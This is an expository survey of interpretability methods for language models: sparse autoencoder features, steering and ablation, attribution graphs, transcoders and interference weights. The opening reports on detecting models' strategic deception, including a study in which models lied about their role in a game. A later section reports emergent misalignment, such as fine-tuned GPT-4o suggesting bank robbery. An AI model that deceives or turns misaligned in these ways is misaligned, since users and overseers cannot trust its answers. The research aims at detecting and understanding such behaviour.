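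To show that a feature detects the model's own deception, researchers would have to measure its specificity and sensitivity, as Bricken and colleagues did for Arabic script. That requires examples in which someone knows whether the model was deceiving. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers don't yet have the examples they need. It defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to accomplish something, so the right label depends on what the model believes and wants. For instance, a model that researchers trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice might have learned only a reflex, with no aim of making Alice believe anything. A model that lies when told to play a deceptive character may just be following instructions. In other cases the prompt may change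 what the model believes, so that a false answer is honest.

An inactive deception feature is not evidence that a model is being honest. In *The Secret Agenda*, a small, preliminary study, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) found that features automatically labeled as related to deception mostly stayed inactive while models lied about their role in a game.

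## Evidence from interventions: what happens when a feature is removed or amplified

A learned feature can have a clear label and still be a pattern in the text that the rest of the network does not use. To rule this out, researchers examine how the feature affects the rest of the network. Bricken and colleagues could treat these effects as an independent check because SAE training does not use them.

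### Logit weights

In a one-layer model, little stands between the MLP and the output, so most of a feature's effect can be computed from the weights. The logit weights of learned feature i are

W_U · L · π · W_out · dᵢ

W_out maps the feature's direction dᵢ into the residual stream. π, which subtracts the mean, and L, a fixed diagonal matrix, then approximate the final rescaling step. W_U produces one logit per vocabulary token. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so Bricken and colleagues shifted each feature's weights to have a median of zero.

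A feature with activation f raises a token's logit by f times the feature's weight on that token. With a weight of 0.5 and an activation of 6, the logit rises by 3, which multiplies the token's odds by about 20.

Most of the Arabic-script feature's weights cluster around zero. A small, separate group of large positive weights is for Arabic characters and the pieces of characters that the tokenizer produces. Bricken and colleagues suspect that the weights near zero are interference, partly because they agree much less between two separately trained models than the large weights do.

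Logit weights also determined the correct answers in the test where Claude predicted output tokens from explanations. Claude was 74 per cent accurate for features, which suggests that the same description tends to fit both what activates a feature and the tokens it promotes, though far from always.

Logit weights can overstate a feature's importance. The weights may be too small to matter once multiplied by typical activations, or the feature may be active only where other features have already made its tokens very unlikely. The fixed approximation of the rescaling may also be inaccurate. Changing the feature and running the model shows its actual effect on the output.

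### Removing and pinning the Arabic-script feature

An intervention on a learned feature replaces its activation fᵢ with a chosen value c and leaves the rest of the activation vector alone:

x′ = x + (c − fᵢ) dᵢ

Setting c to zero is ablation. Holding it at some other value is steering, also called pinning or clamping.

When Bricken and colleagues ablated the Arabic-script feature throughout a text, the model got worse at predicting Arabic tokens. It got better only at predicting punctuation that other scripts also use, such as the full stop. The effects were larger where the feature had been more active.

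Ablation also showed why the DNA feature fires on the characters "5'-", which had seemed like an error because they are not DNA. They often come just before DNA, and removing the feature there made the model worse at predicting the sequence that followed.

In the pinning experiment, the model was given the numbers from 1 to 10 while the Arabic feature was held at its highest observed value. The generated text matched the feature's label. Ablation had shown that the model's predictions on real Arabic text depend on the feature. Pinning also shows that the feature can change the output in a context where it would normally be inactive.

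Gao and colleagues measured how narrow such effects are for features in general. They ablated learned features one at a time in GPT-2 Small and recorded the change v in every logit over 16 token positions, N numbers in all. The effective share of logits affected is

(Σ|v|)² / (N · Σv²)

One measure of how broadly an intervention affects a model's output is 1 if every logit changes by the same amount and 1/N if only one of the N logits changes. Learned features scored 0.10 to 0.14, while single coordinates of the residual stream scored about 0.60. Learned features therefore have more specific effects than coordinates do, although a narrow effect can still be hard to interpret.

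### Steering Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues clamped features in Claude 3 Sonnet to multiples of their highest observed activation:

| Feature | Multiple of its maximum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 | Sonnet describes itself as the bridge |
| Transit infrastructure | 5 | Sonnet mentions a bridge where it otherwise would not |
| Code error | 3 | Sonnet reports an error in correct code |
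| Code error | −5 | Sonnet gives the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug |
| Addition | 5 | Sonnet treats a function that multiplies as one that adds |

The researchers had labelled these features from texts that activate them. In the bridge and transit experiments, they steered the model on prompts where the features were inactive, so the labels predicted behaviour in new situations. This is good evidence that the labels describe what the directions can do. For the bridge feature, the evidence shows little more than that. Sonnet claims to be a bridge when the feature is set to ten times its normal maximum, but the feature might have a much more modest role when someone asks how to get to the bridge.

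The code-error results are more informative because they include both amplifying and suppressing the feature. A feature that only promoted the wording of error messages could explain the amplification result, but suppressing it would not obviously lead Sonnet to predict what the faulty code should have returned. When the prompt ended with a marker for a new line of code, Sonnet also rewrote the function without the bug, though this depended on the details of the prompt. However, suppression set the feature to −5, a value it cannot reach on any real text because the SAE's ReLU never outputs a negative number.

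Amplifying the addition feature produced a specific error. When asked for the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2, Sonnet answered 3 and said that the function returns the sum. Templeton and colleagues also found some evidence that the feature matters in normal operation. When Sonnet worked through code that did add numbers, the feature was among the ten with the largest estimated effect on the answer.

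In "Scaling Monosemanticity", clamping a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum activation made Claude 3 Sonnet alternate between racist abuse and condemning itself for it. The paper notes that this does not mean Sonnet would say such things when operating normally. Successful steering also does not show that an SAE is the best way to find a steering direction, since simpler methods can find them too.

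### Removing features that are already active

Ablating features that a prompt already activates comes closer to showing how the model normally uses them. Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". They ablated each active feature at each position and measured the effect on the logit of "Sacramento" relative to "Albany", the most likely wrong answer. The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which are plausible steps towards the answer.

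A search limited to the most active features would have missed these steps. The Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation and the California feature 97th, and only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects.

A second prompt, about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, served as a control. The features for Bryant and the Lakers still mattered most, but those for California and Los Angeles had little effect. So the first result wasn't just a list of everything Sonnet associates with Bryant.

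Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, the important features mostly represented the input or the output, with no interesting steps in between. They suspect that the relevant computation for those prompts happens before or after the middle layer, where they trained their SAEs.

A small ablation effect is harder to interpret than a large one, because a model may still use a feature whose removal changes nothing. Several learned features respond to Arabic script, so when one is removed, the others may perform much of its function. Later layers can also compensate for a missing component.

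### Replacing a whole layer

Single features say little about how much of a layer the SAE has captured. For that, researchers replace the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measure the model's loss. The usual score compares this with the damage from setting the activations to zero:

share recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

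In the one-layer model, the dictionary of 4,096 features recovered 79 per cent of the MLP's contribution, and the dictionary of 131,072 recovered 94.5 per cent.

Bricken and colleagues advise taking these numbers "with a significant grain of salt". They expect a long tail of rare features, so each further percentage point would require more features than the last. The score also doesn't measure whether anyone understands the features that produced it.

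The choice of baseline also inflates the SAE's score, especially in the residual stream. Zeroing an MLP layer leaves the model's other paths intact, whereas zeroing the whole stream removes everything the later layers would have received at that point, so the loss becomes enormous. If a model's loss is 2.0 normally and 12.0 with the stream at zero, a reconstruction that gives a loss of 2.18 scores 98.2 per cent. But loss falls slowly as training compute grows, so a gap of 0.18 can separate a strong model from a much weaker one.

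Gao and colleagues prefer to substitute an SAE's reconstructions for a model's activations and estimate how much pretraining compute a model would need to reach the resulting loss. Their SAE for GPT-4 recovers 98.2 per cent of the loss relative to setting the activations to zero, but the resulting loss corresponds to only 10 per cent of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

A stricter version of the test would replace each feature's activations with values predicted from its explanation, so that the result depends only on what the explanations capture. Bricken and colleagues estimated that naively using a large language model to make these predictions, for 100,000 features on one text of 4,096 tokens, would cost $12,500 to $25,000 at 2023 prices. Gao and colleagues tried the test on GPT-2 Small with much simpler explanations, lists of short token patterns with wildcards. The resulting model did better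 than a weak baseline that predicts each token only from the one before it.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

The difference between an activation vector and its reconstruction could be random noise, but it isn't. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this error in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They fitted a linear map from the activation x to the error e:

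e = Bx + r

The SAE's error is the sum of a linear part, Bx, and a nonlinear remainder, r. Bx explained 15 to 72 per cent of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. A separate linear fit explained 70 to 95 per cent of the variance in the error's squared length. Larger SAEs tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones.

The linear error shrinks as the dictionary grows, so it probably contains features that the SAE has not yet learned. In the middle layers, however, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant at a given sparsity. If that trend continues, larger dictionaries of the same kind will never remove it. SAEs trained on the nonlinear error reconstructed their target less well than SAEs trained on the linear error, and their units were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. A stronger encoder reduced the total error by 3 to 5 per cent but hardly changed the nonlinear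 part.

The model uses information that the SAE fails to reconstruct. When Engels and colleagues restored either part of the error to the reconstruction, the model's loss fell roughly in proportion to that part's size. Wes Gurnee had earlier reported that SAE errors degraded the model's performance more than random changes of the same length. Engels and colleagues cite follow-up work in which this gap disappeared when the random changes pointed along the difference between two real activations. SAE errors therefore seem to do about as much damage as realistic changes of the same size.

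### Activations outside the normal range

Steering a feature to ten times its natural maximum puts the network in a state it never reaches on its own. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(f − 2), where f is the feature's activation as a multiple of that maximum. On real text f never exceeds 1, so the neuron outputs 0. At f = 10 it outputs 8, so the steered behaviour may come partly from a neuron that has no role in normal operation.

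Even moderate interventions can push activations outside their normal range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. In real models, they found that several common interventions moved activations away from their natural distribution, as did SAE reconstructions without any steering. The shift is harmless if later layers ignore its direction, but Grant and colleagues call it pernicious if it activates hidden pathways like the neuron above.

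Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the researchers could switch them off to see which interventions depended on them. In one task, the models continued sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she", and Liu and Chen trained an intervention to find a direction that would switch the pronoun. In three of the four pathway designs, 81 to 100 per cent of the intervention's successes came mainly through the planted pathways. Distance from natural activations did not help identify these cases, because interventions that worked through a planted pathway stayed closer to natural activations on this task than genuine ones did.

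The results for unmodified models are more reassuring. With standard interventions, at most 0.8 per cent of successes relied on later neurons being outside their normal range. But this check detects almost no cases in which every neuron stays within its range but the combination is unnatural. Liu and Chen also did not test SAE features at many times their maximum, so the low figure doesn't show that the Golden Gate Bridge experiment avoided this problem. They point out that unnatural activity may be acceptable if the claim is only that a direction is sufficient to control behaviour, but it is a problem for claims about the mechanism the model normally uses.

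### Persona features and emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. For example, after OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance, it suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause with an SAE of 2.1 million units.

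"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" compares GPT-4o's sparse autoencoder features before and after fine-tuning that made it misaligned. Using 44 prompts, the researchers picked the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most. They steered with each one and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly while leaving at most 10 per cent of answers incoherent. The strongest, called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

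This is better evidence than amplification alone, because the feature also became more active without any steering. Its rise perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the experiments. The rise was already visible when 5 per cent of the training data was bad, even though the misalignment score was still zero.

The result still does not fully explain the mechanism. Subtracting a direction differs from ablating a feature because it can push the model past neutral towards the opposite behaviour. No single feature reproduced the mix of bad behaviour seen in any of the retrained models, and Wang and colleagues say they have a limited understanding of how the features relate to behaviour.

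They also selected the features by looking at models that were already misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) avoids this by extracting persona directions before the training that causes misalignment, so the directions cannot have been fitted to its results. It compares the effects of these directions with those of matched random directions.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the steering experiments on four open models, with about 30 hand-picked features in each. About a fifth of these features caused misalignment. As a control in three of the models, they steered with random features from the same pool, which consisted of the features whose activations had changed most. At their best settings, the random features produced misaligned answers 0.06 to 0.20 per cent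 of the time on average, compared with 2.2 to 4.6 per cent for the hand-picked features. The effect therefore depends on which feature is steered.

One feature in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, while harmful training produced them at most 35 per cent of the time in any of the models. But how strongly a feature caused misalignment did not predict how well subtracting it would remove misalignment. In Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, subtracting the features that were best at causing misalignment did not consistently remove it across the three kinds of harmful training data. Vetter and colleagues suggest that subtraction works best when the feature matches whatever is causing the misalignment in that model.

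## Circuits between features, for one prompt and for all prompts

Steering and ablation show how a learned feature affects the output, but not the steps between the feature and the output. To describe a mechanism, researchers also need to know which features activate which others. They can trace these connections on one prompt, where nearly all features are inactive, or work them out from the weights, which are the same for every prompt.

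### Attribution and transcoders

Measuring every feature's effect by ablation takes a separate run of the model for each one. Attribution is a faster estimate. It multiplies the activation of a source feature s by the slope of its effect on a target t:

attribution = aₛ · ∂t/∂aₛ

If t depends linearly on aₛ, the attribution equals the change that ablation would cause. Otherwise the two can differ greatly. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(a − 2) and a is 3. Its value is 1 and its slope is 1, so the attribution is 3, but ablating a lowers the value by only 1.

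In 2024, Samuel Marks and colleagues used such estimates to build sparse feature circuits, which are graphs whose nodes are SAE features. They applied the method to subject-verb agreement, such as choosing between "is" and "are", according to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025).

A circuit of SAE features still has to pass through the model's own MLP layers. Each SAE feature typically combines a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda argue that such circuits either become too large to study or mix the layer's general behaviour with its behaviour on particular inputs.

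Their solution is the transcoder. It has the same parts as an SAE, but it reads the MLP layer's input and predicts the layer's output, so it can stand in for the layer. Leaving attention aside, a transcoder feature s contributes this much to the input of a feature t in a later layer:

aₛ · (dₛ · eₜ)

Here dₛ is the direction that s writes to the residual stream, and eₜ is the vector that t uses to read from it. The activation aₛ depends on the prompt, but the product dₛ · eₜ is a fixed virtual weight.

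Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on language models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports a similar result for FLUX.1 [schnell], an image generator. In all six settings it compared, transcoders were as accurate as, or modestly more accurate than, SAEs with the same number of active units.

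### The replacement model

At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea to whole models with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer but helps to predict the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

a_k = JumpReLU(E_k x_k)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ D_k→ℓ a_k, summed over all layers k up to ℓ

E_k contains the reading vectors of the features at layer k, and D_k→ℓ contains the directions that those features write at layer ℓ. Training minimises the squared error at all layers plus a sparsity penalty. The largest version for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token and a reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token and a reconstruction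 error of about 21.7 per cent.

Cross-layer transcoders make circuits shorter because each feature can write to several layers. Models often strengthen the same information at one layer after another, and per-layer transcoders need a new feature at each of those layers. On the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer transcoders produced a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them all with features in the first layer.

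Substituting the transcoder's predictions for all the MLP outputs gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts. These included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence, which excludes the easiest predictions. Small errors also accumulate from layer to layer.

To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They add back the difference between the real and predicted MLP outputs, and freeze the attention patterns and the denominators of the rescaling steps at their values on that prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which applies the method to open models, notes that the local replacement model behaves identically to the original, but only on that input. This exact match is not evidence that the features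 are right, because adding back the difference corrects any error in the predicted outputs.

With those quantities frozen, the only remaining nonlinearity is each feature's own threshold. The attribution graph has an edge from each source to each later target, with the value

Aₛ→ₜ = aₛ · wₛ→ₜ

where wₛ→ₜ adds up every path between them through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Suppose that a feature for Texas receives 0.5 per unit from a Dallas feature with activation 4, and 0.3 per unit from a "state" feature with activation 2. Its incoming edges are 2 and 0.6. If an error node adds 0.4, the total input is 3, so the error accounts for about 13 per cent of it.

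The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the likely output tokens and error nodes, which represent whatever the transcoder failed to predict. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so nobody can trace them back further. A short prompt can produce millions of edges.

To decide what to keep, the researchers take the absolute values of the edges and scale those entering each node to add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these scaled edges, the influence of each node on every other, over paths of any length, is

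A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

By default they keep the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, which typically removes nine nodes in ten. They then group features with similar roles into "supernodes" by hand.

### Adding 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Haiku arrives at 95 for the prompt "calc: 36+59=". Only 10,000 such problems use numbers from 0 to 99, so they could plot each feature's activation on all of them. The plots exposed mistakes in labels they had based on ordinary text. One feature responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, but it had looked like a feature for sums ending in 5 because of what came next in the text.

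The graph has parallel paths. On one path, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate the feature for that pair of digits, which activates features for sums ending in 5. On the others, features for the rough size of each number activate features for rough sums, such as "about 92". The paths meet at features for sums ending in 95.

A short argument explains why the model needs the digit-pair feature as an intermediate step. Measure a feature's input relative to its threshold, so that the feature fires when the input is positive. If the feature reads the two numbers directly, its input is a sum of separate contributions, f(x, y) = g(x) + h(y), and so

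f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

If a feature fires on both 1+4 and 2+3, the left side is positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive, so the feature also fires on 1+3 or 2+4, neither of which sums to 5. Therefore, no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in a single step.

To test the graph, the researchers changed features in Haiku itself, setting each supernode to the negative of its original value. Reversing "ends in 6" suppressed the digit-pair feature and the features for sums ending in 5 and for sums ending in 95. The rough-sum features stayed mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98. Reversing the rough-size features suppressed the rough sums but left the last-digit path intact.

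The interventions support the separation into paths better than they support a detailed account of each digit. The answer 98 has the right tens digit, and its last digit is what 9+9 would give, as if Haiku had replaced the 6 with a second 9. But the same reasoning predicts that reversing "ends in 9" would produce 92, and it produced 91.

### What the interventions can confirm

Some agreement between a graph and an intervention is automatic. During these tests, the researchers freeze attention and fix the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer. Up to that layer, the direct effect of one feature on the next comes from the same vectors that determined the edge in the graph. If A activates B and B activates C, suppressing A must reduce B's input. The researchers learn something new only from whether C and the output also change.

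The tests are also coarse. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features at once and chose the layer range that gave the largest effect. They often had to set features to negative values because setting them to zero did not change the output enough. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism.

On 20 prompts, they also ablated every feature and compared the effects on later features with the influence values from the graphs, finding a rank correlation of 0.72. They then made matching changes in the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8, but the squared error was already about 40 per cent. The models diverged much further over later layers, particularly in the size of the effects. The graphs are therefore more reliable for neighbouring steps than for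 long chains.

A more demanding test replaces one intermediate step with another. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies this test to the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph contained a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and a direct one from Dallas to Austin. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the "say a capital" features largely unaffected. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

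The swap is a stronger test than the ablations on the Kobe Bryant prompt, which showed that a California feature mattered to the answer. In the swap, changing only the state changed the answer to the new state's capital, as the two-step account predicts. Lindsey and colleagues also chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects.

### Prompts that the graphs do not explain

Lindsey and colleagues report that graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their examples as proof that certain mechanisms exist and warn that the selection is biased towards what the tools can detect. In one example, where Haiku had to rhyme with "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the next line, and altering these features changed how the line ended. The researchers found such planning features in about half of the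 poems they examined. In the other half, Haiku might not have planned, or the transcoder might have lacked the right features.

Frozen attention causes many of the failures. When a text has already mentioned "Aunt Sally" and reaches "Aunt" again, the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to it. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues could explain this step in small models by reading the QK circuit, so Ameisen and colleagues call their own result something of a regression. The same problem arose with a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the question but did not show how Haiku had matched that letter to 1945.

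Errors can also hide a mechanism. Haiku refused a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source.

Standard graphs also leave out inactive features, even when the inactivity matters. Haiku has features for "can't answer", which other features suppress when a question mentions a well-known person. Explaining why Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan therefore requires knowing what suppressed them. The researchers found the "can't answer" features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

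The cross-layer design can make a mechanism look simpler than it is. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features activating each other across several layers, but the cross-layer graph did not show this. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates the problem in a toy model with known circuits, where the transcoder represented multi-step circuits as sums of one-step circuits.

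A sparsity penalty could lead a cross-layer transcoder to leave out intermediate steps. Suppose feature A activates feature B, which then activates feature C. Two per-layer transcoders need both A and B to be active to reproduce this. A cross-layer feature for A can also write what B would have written, so B can stay inactive, which lowers the penalty. The paper finds preliminary signs that the two kinds of transcoder sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour in real language models.

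### Later work on attribution graphs

Researchers outside Anthropic also use attribution graphs. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to a version of Gemma 3 that takes images as well as text.

Other work makes the graphs easier to produce. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is an open software library for training cross-layer transcoders and building graphs from them. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates the labelling of features, which otherwise takes a lot of human work. These tools don't solve the problem of frozen attention. Ameisen and colleagues suggested attributing each attention score to pairs of features, one at the position that attends and one at the position it attends to, but the number of pairs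 grows quadratically.

A more basic question is whether the graphs need transcoders at all. Ameisen and colleagues had also built graphs from neurons, setting weak activations to zero, and found that both kinds of transcoder did much better. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 open transcoders and found many features that closely match a single neuron in both what they read and what they write. In the last third of the layers, such features made up at least 40 per cent of the graph nodes for all but one of the transcoders. They were much less common in early layers.

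Shabalin and Piotrowski also kept only the strongest neurons in MLP layers on each token. At first this worked badly, as Ameisen and colleagues had found. But training one linear correction for the neurons' combined output kept the model's predictions closer to the original's than transcoders did. Transcoders still reconstructed the MLP output more accurately, so part of what they reconstruct seems to have little effect on the model's predictions.

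Transcoder features still did better than neurons on other tests. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers looked for a unit whose strongest example contained the phrase. They found a matching transcoder feature for 75.6 per cent of the phrases and almost no matching neurons. Neurons were about as interpretable as features when highly active, but less so over their full range. In graphs for Gemma models, the Gemma Scope transcoders also left less of the influence on the output unexplained than neurons did. The results mainly weaken the assumption that every node in a late-layer graph is something only a transcoder could find.

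### From one prompt to all prompts

An attribution graph explains a model's behavior on only one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues found no single feature for saying "during" that was active on all 12 prompts they tried, even though Haiku completes each prompt with that word. Virtual weights apply to all prompts, but many of them are misleading.

For a cross-layer transcoder, the virtual weight from s to t is the dot product of t's reading vector with the sum of the directions that s writes in the layers between them. This weight leaves out connections through attention, whose strength depends on the prompt. In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues examined a feature that promotes the names of games. Many of its largest virtual weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games.

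The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are features, so nearly every pair of features has a nonzero virtual weight, even if the two never occur together. This would be true even if researchers had found exactly the right features. In the pentagon network from the toy models, for example, the weights between different features would ideally be 0, but each feature has a weight of −1.171 to the two that are not its neighbours. Someone who didn't know that the network is only meant to copy its inputs might think this inhibition serves a purpose.

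On a single prompt, most of these connections disappear because their sources are inactive (aₛ = 0). Olah and colleagues say they studied attribution graphs primarily to avoid interference weights.

Bricken and colleagues saw signs of interference when they compared the Arabic-script features of their two separately trained models. The features' activations had a correlation of 0.91 across texts, but their logit weights had a correlation of only 0.23, because the weights were similar mainly for Arabic tokens, where they were large.

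In an extreme case, two features that fired on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations, had an activation correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights were negatively correlated. The only token with a high weight in both was the full stop that comes next. Training probably did not constrain the models' weights for the other tokens, because other parts of the network already made those tokens very unlikely.

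### A toy model of interference weights

In 2025, Olah and colleagues tested this explanation by treating the toy model of superposition as a circuit that should copy each feature to its own output, whereas the original experiments treated it as a way to store features. They trained the model with 20 dimensions and 100 features, each active 2 per cent of the time. The virtual weights are the entries of U = WᵀW.

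To estimate how much interference to expect, suppose every feature has a weight of exactly 1 to itself. The eigenvalues of U then add up to 100. At most 20 of them are non-zero, so their squares add up to at least 100²/20 = 500. The squares of all the entries of U add up to the same number, and the diagonal contributes only 100. The squares of the other 9,900 entries, which should all be zero, therefore add up to at least 400, which gives those entries a root mean square of at least 0.2.

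The trained model looked much like the language models. Most of its weights formed a broad group around zero, with a smaller group of large positive weights. When the researchers trained a second copy from a different starting point, the large weights were positive in both copies, but the other weights were unrelated between the two. The researchers had stopped training early because the resulting weights resembled those of the language models more closely. With full training, the real weights agreed perfectly between copies, while the interference weights became more regular but still did not fully agree.

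In this example, discarding small weights would remove the interference. Olah and colleagues then built a harder case, in which the network had to approximate a random set of connections between 128 features in 16 dimensions. In that case, the real and interference weights overlapped in size. The base64 feature of Bricken and colleagues shows the same overlap, so a size cutoff would not separate real weights from interference in language models either.

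Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of interference. The first is the difference between each observed weight and the weight an ideal, larger model would have. The second counts a weight as interference if removing it doesn't increase the loss. Both are impractical for large models. A dictionary of 10 million features has 10¹⁴ pairs, and testing even one weight properly takes a lot of data.

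Cheaper measures use how often features are active together. Ameisen and colleagues multiply each virtual weight Vₛₜ by a statistic of the activations:

E[aₛ aₜ] / E[aₜ] · Vₛₜ

This removes connections between features that are never active together, and it made the game feature's strongest connections much easier to understand. But it can rank a tiny weight highly just because the two features are often active together. It also misses inhibition, because if s reliably turns t off, the two are never active together.

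Restricting the domain also helps. When Ameisen and colleagues looked only at features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 addition problems, most connections among these features made sense. The connections showed the same pattern as the graph for 36 + 59, but for other pairs of numbers as well. This gives a general account of how the model adds, but doesn't cover its other computations.

Olah and colleagues ask readers to hold all their conclusions with low confidence. They think it likely that alignment research can mostly ignore interference weights, but they are not fully convinced. The weights are part of the model and may be one cause of adversarial examples.

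### Every virtual weight in a small language model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured interference in a trained language model small enough to examine completely. The model has one layer, four attention heads and about 2.9 million parameters. They trained a transcoder with 4,096 features on its MLP layer and multiplied out every connection between tokens, positions, features and logits. The 5,120 inputs are 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions.

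| Connection | Size | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to logits, directly | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Inputs to features, directly | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Features to logits | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| Inputs to logits, through a head | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Inputs to features, through a head | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Pairs of inputs, setting attention | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.9 million |
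| Total | | 331.4 million |

With an added term for the transcoder's error, this expanded model reproduces the original's outputs exactly. It has over 100 times as many weights.

The main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". After "IN", the model should predict "E". The direct path raises " Mrs" most, the attention path raises "ely" most, and the MLP path raises "ATION" most. But all three also raise "E" somewhat, and their sum favours it.

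The largest direct weight from "IN" goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight connects a token directly to a logit and involves no learned features, so a faulty transcoder cannot explain it.

Turner and colleagues use two measures to decide what such a weight does. Effectiveness is an estimate of how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. For a weight w from a source with activation s to the logit of token j, which has probability pⱼ, it is

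effectiveness = ½ w² · E[s² pⱼ (1 − pⱼ)]

The average is over text. Suppose a source has activation 1. A weight of 4 to a token with a probability of one in a million scores about 0.000008, while a weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.3 scores 0.105. The smaller weight's score is about 13,000 times as high because the larger weight affects a token that the model would almost never produce anyway.

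Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when someone removes the weight. For the same kind of weight, it is

helpfulness = E[ln(1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw · 1ⱼ]

where 1ⱼ is 1 if j is the actual next token and 0 otherwise. When w is positive, the logarithm is always negative, because raising the logit of j takes probability away from every other token. The weight can help only through the second term, when j really does come next. For "IN" and "utions" this never happens in the training data, so the weight is harmful every time it has any effect.

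Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, followed by other plausible endings in capital letters. The weight to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the best ones. But large weights are not always misleading. A feature for Chinese text has its largest weights to the Chinese full stop and pieces of Chinese characters, which help. The largest weights from a feature for the ends of French and other European words are to Arabic-script tokens and do not help.

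Across the whole model, both helpful and harmful weights occur at every size. Effectiveness separates them better, but only at the highest values, where nearly all the weights are helpful. At moderate values, the two are still mixed. Within each kind of connection, the most effective helpful weight is at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

### Removing interference does not leave a simple model

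Turner and colleagues then removed weights from the expanded model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss in nats (units based on the natural logarithm). The original model's loss was 3.38, compared with 8.32 for giving every token equal probability.

| Weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

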